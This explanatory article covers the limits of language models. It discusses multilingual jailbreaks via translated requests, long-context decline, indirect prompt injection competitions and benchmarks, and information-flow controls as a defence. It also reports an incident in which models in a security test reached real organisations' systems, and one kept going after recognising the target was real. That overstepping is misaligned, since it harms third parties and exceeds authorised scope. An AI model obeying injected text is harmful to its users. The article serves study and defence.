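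Models that share a vocabulary can also share its weak tokens. OpenAI states that its downloadable gpt-oss models use a tokeniser that extends the one in its earlier GPT-4o and o4-mini. A developer who finds a weak token in one of these models therefore has a reason to test it in the others, although whether it causes a fault there depends on the training data.

### Safety training in other languages and formats

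During safety training, developers show a model harmful requests and reward it for refusing them. Much of this training data is in English, so developers rely on the model to apply what it has learned to other languages.

The assumption that a model's safeguards will work in any language used to fail badly. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach, who translated unsafe English requests into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. In 2024 Deng and colleagues found that prompts in such languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to elicit harmful content, even when the user meant no harm.

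Simply translating a harmful request now gets a harmful answer much less often. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reused the requests from Deng's study. An older model gave harmful answers to 83% of them in one language, but the newer models rarely did so in any of the four low-resource languages tested. English still had the lowest rate for every model, though the differences within each model were too small to rule out chance. Language more clearly affected whether the answer was irrelevant or made no sense, so somebody with an honest medical question could get worse help in one of these languages. The tests used single messages, so the results may not apply to longer conversations.

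Safety training may also work less well in some languages than in others, even when it helps in all of them. *LSR* (2026) cites an earlier study in which safety training reduced harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. If a model gave 10 harmful answers per 100 risky requests before training, it would give 5.5 afterwards in high-resource languages and 8 in low-resource ones.

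Two studies from 2026 looked for the cause inside the networks. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* found that the networks' internal activity often distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in lower-resource languages, but that this difference did not lead to a refusal. The researchers improved refusals without retraining the network by adjusting how it used this difference. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found that requests in such languages were only weakly connected to the internal patterns produced by English safety training. The second study's evidence is correlational, but both results are consistent with a model detecting that a request is harmful without connecting this to the refusals it learned in English.

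Changing the format of a request can also cause problems. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes tests in 12 Indian languages in which the model had to answer in JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. The model refused more often, but this did not prevent the harmful answers. A team that counted only refusals would have concluded that the format made the model safer.

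Developers can add a guard model, a second model that screens requests and answers. One recent guard model covers 17 languages and another 119, but their training data rely heavily on machine translation from English. Translated data may lack the slang, insults and local disputes that appear in people's real messages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) presents a dataset of more than a million safety prompts in 44 languages, built to fill this gap. The training data exclude every prompt derived from a test example, because a model could otherwise score well by recognising variations of examples it had already seen. The paper's tests found safety gaps that an English-only evaluation misses.

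### Long inputs

Language models usually have an explicit limit only on the length of their input. Claude Opus 5 accepts up to a million tokens, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, but it may start to make more mistakes well before the input reaches that length.

One possible reason lies in attention, the step in which the network decides how much each earlier token should influence the next prediction. Attention gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights with the softmax formula. Suppose that one token matters and scores 8 points more than each of the others. Among n tokens its weight is

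e⁸ / (e⁸ + n − 1).

This is 75% when n is 1,000, about 3% when n is 100,000, and 0.3% when n is a million. A real network performs many such calculations and can learn larger differences between scores, so the example shows why length could matter but not how much it does.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on four tasks and found that performance fell as inputs grew longer, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information and the inputs contained no distractions. A simple way to test a model on long inputs is to hide a fact in a long document and ask for it. A model could pass that test and still reason less well with the fact than it would in a short document.

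*CL-bench* (2026) measures how well models learn new material from a long text and apply it. Every model did worse as the text grew. GPT-5.1 held up best, but it solved only 16.2% of the tasks with 32,000 tokens or more. Opus 5 accepts inputs so long that 32,000 tokens is only about 3% of its limit. Length may not explain the whole decline, since a longer text usually contains more to learn.

It is hard to tell whether a model does worse on long texts because of their length or because their questions are harder. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that used texts at their natural length, because cutting a text can remove information and padding it can confuse the model. But the short and long texts came from different collections of questions, so any drop in performance on the long texts may be due to harder questions.

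The decline also varies between models. *FronTalk* (2026) tested models on building websites over long conversations, which could exceed 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the length fairly well, while Claude 4 Sonnet began well but its performance then dropped sharply. It improved when the researchers showed it less of the conversation, even as little as 10,000 tokens. A developer could therefore get better results by sending the model less text than it accepts, if the omitted text doesn't matter. All these studies appeared before Opus 5, so they can't show how well it works with a million tokens.

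### Instructions hidden in data

An agent that summarises email has to read messages from strangers. Its developers assume that it will treat those messages as data and take instructions only from its user. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker breaks this assumption by placing instructions in an email, web page or file so that the agent carries them out when it reads the text.

The attack is possible because the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give the parts different authority. But the network processes all the tokens in the same way, so words in the email can still affect what the agent does next.

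*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack 13 models. To succeed, a contestant usually had to make the agent do something harmful and not reveal it in its final message to the user. In one scenario, the harm was hiding an email about a contract deadline. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

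The contestants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers often lack. The researchers therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable these agents are to a single-turn attack. But the rates average over beginners and experts, so they don't measure the chance that a skilled and persistent attacker will eventually succeed.

A more recent test gives the attacker up to 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes most of the results in the table, and the Opus 4.8 result comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

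| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic published these figures about its own and its competitors' models, using a test designed by another company, the security firm Gray Swan. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵). The measured figure is 20%, which suggests that repeated attacks tend to fail in some situations and succeed easily in others. A low average success rate can therefore include a few situations in which an attacker nearly always succeeds.

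An attack's success can depend more on the setting than on the model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the second figure only to 57.1%. Safeguards worked much better for the later Opus 4.8 in a web browser, where they cut the success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat.

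The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were independent trials, the rule of three would put the true success rate below about 2.3%, with 95% confidence. But this limit applies only to attacks like those tested, and attackers adapt. Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks have beaten defences that no attack had beaten in earlier tests.

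Other benchmarks from 2026 give higher rates. *INFUSE* reports that an average of 19.6% of attacks compromised the agent when another language model judged the outcome, and 15.4% when a fixed set of rules did. The average covers older and smaller models as well as newer ones. In *LivePI*, success depended on where the hostile text appeared. Attacks by email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks through shared code snippets never succeeded against four of the models but succeeded 20% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An agent tested only with email therefore needs a new test before it reads code.

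### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Schneier on Security describes prompt injection as impossible to prevent in general, and OpenAI has said that the problem may never be fully solved. Engineers can still limit the damage by using controls outside the model to restrict what the agent may do after it reads untrusted text.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions two methods that Microsoft uses. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, which helps only as long as the model respects the marks. FIDES uses information-flow control, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Suppose the heating firm has an agent that reads tenants' emails and can adjust the boiler. Information-flow control would work roughly like this:

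1. A program labels the firm's own instructions "trusted" and every email "untrusted".
2. Anything the agent produces after it has read an email also gets the label "untrusted".
3. Before the agent changes the boiler's settings, a separate program checks the label.
4. If the label is "untrusted", that program blocks the change or asks the caretaker to approve it.

An email that persuades the agent to turn off the heating would then have no effect on the boiler. The firm would no longer have to assume that emails are free of instructions, but it would have to label every source correctly and apply the check to every dangerous action.

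The same rule blocks a tenant's honest request for more heat on Friday. If the firm lets the agent act on such requests, an attacker can send one too. The rule also doesn't protect the agent's written summaries, so a hostile email could still make the agent tell the caretaker that nobody has complained. In the competition, the organisers deliberately chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's normal work, and these are the hardest to block without making the agent useless.

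### A test that was connected to the internet

Developers also make assumptions about an agent's surroundings. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company told its models that a security exercise was a simulation with no internet access. Nobody had properly checked this, and the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic attributes the incidents mainly to faulty test arrangements, since the models had reason to treat what they found as part of the exercise. But one model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while a newer one stopped. Anthropic accepts that testing every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

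### Does broad training make the limits obsolete?

Some people argue that a model with broad enough training no longer needs a stated input range, because its training data includes something similar to almost anything a user could send. The fall in harmful answers to translated requests supports this view. So does the progress of Anthropic's browser agents, although safeguards and targeted training also contributed to it. Unlike the cat-or-dog classifier, a language model can describe a frog or explain that it doesn't recognise the animal.

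The opposing argument is that broad training hides a model's limits. A user who gets sensible answers to hundreds of unusual questions has little reason to expect that one product name will confuse the model. The results for Opus 4.6 show that such experience can mislead. A team that had used it only in the restricted coding environment would have seen 200 failed attacks and no sign that most attacks on the graphical interface would eventually succeed.

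The measurements support a combination of the two. Broad training seems to enlarge the model scope S, but it doesn't reveal where S ends. Some of the clearest gains were on problems that researchers had already measured and published, so they are weaker evidence about problems nobody has looked for. These studies mostly use difficult or hostile inputs, so they can't measure how often an ordinary user reaches a limit.

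More training text also can't settle every case, because some depend on facts that the text doesn't contain. For example, "turn the heating off" is an instruction when the caretaker writes it but only data when it appears in a stranger's email. To tell the difference, a model needs to know who sent the sentence, no matter how often it appeared in training.

A company that uses a language model for one purpose can limit inputs to a much narrower range than the model accepts. The heating firm could limit its assistant to messages in English or Polish, up to 2,000 tokens long, sent from registered tenants' addresses. It could then test the assistant on that range, and a short program could check the length exactly and the language fairly reliably. The sender's address is weaker evidence that a tenant wrote the message, since an attacker may have taken over the account. The firm would also need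 a fallback for a tenant who writes in Tamil, such as passing her message to the caretaker.
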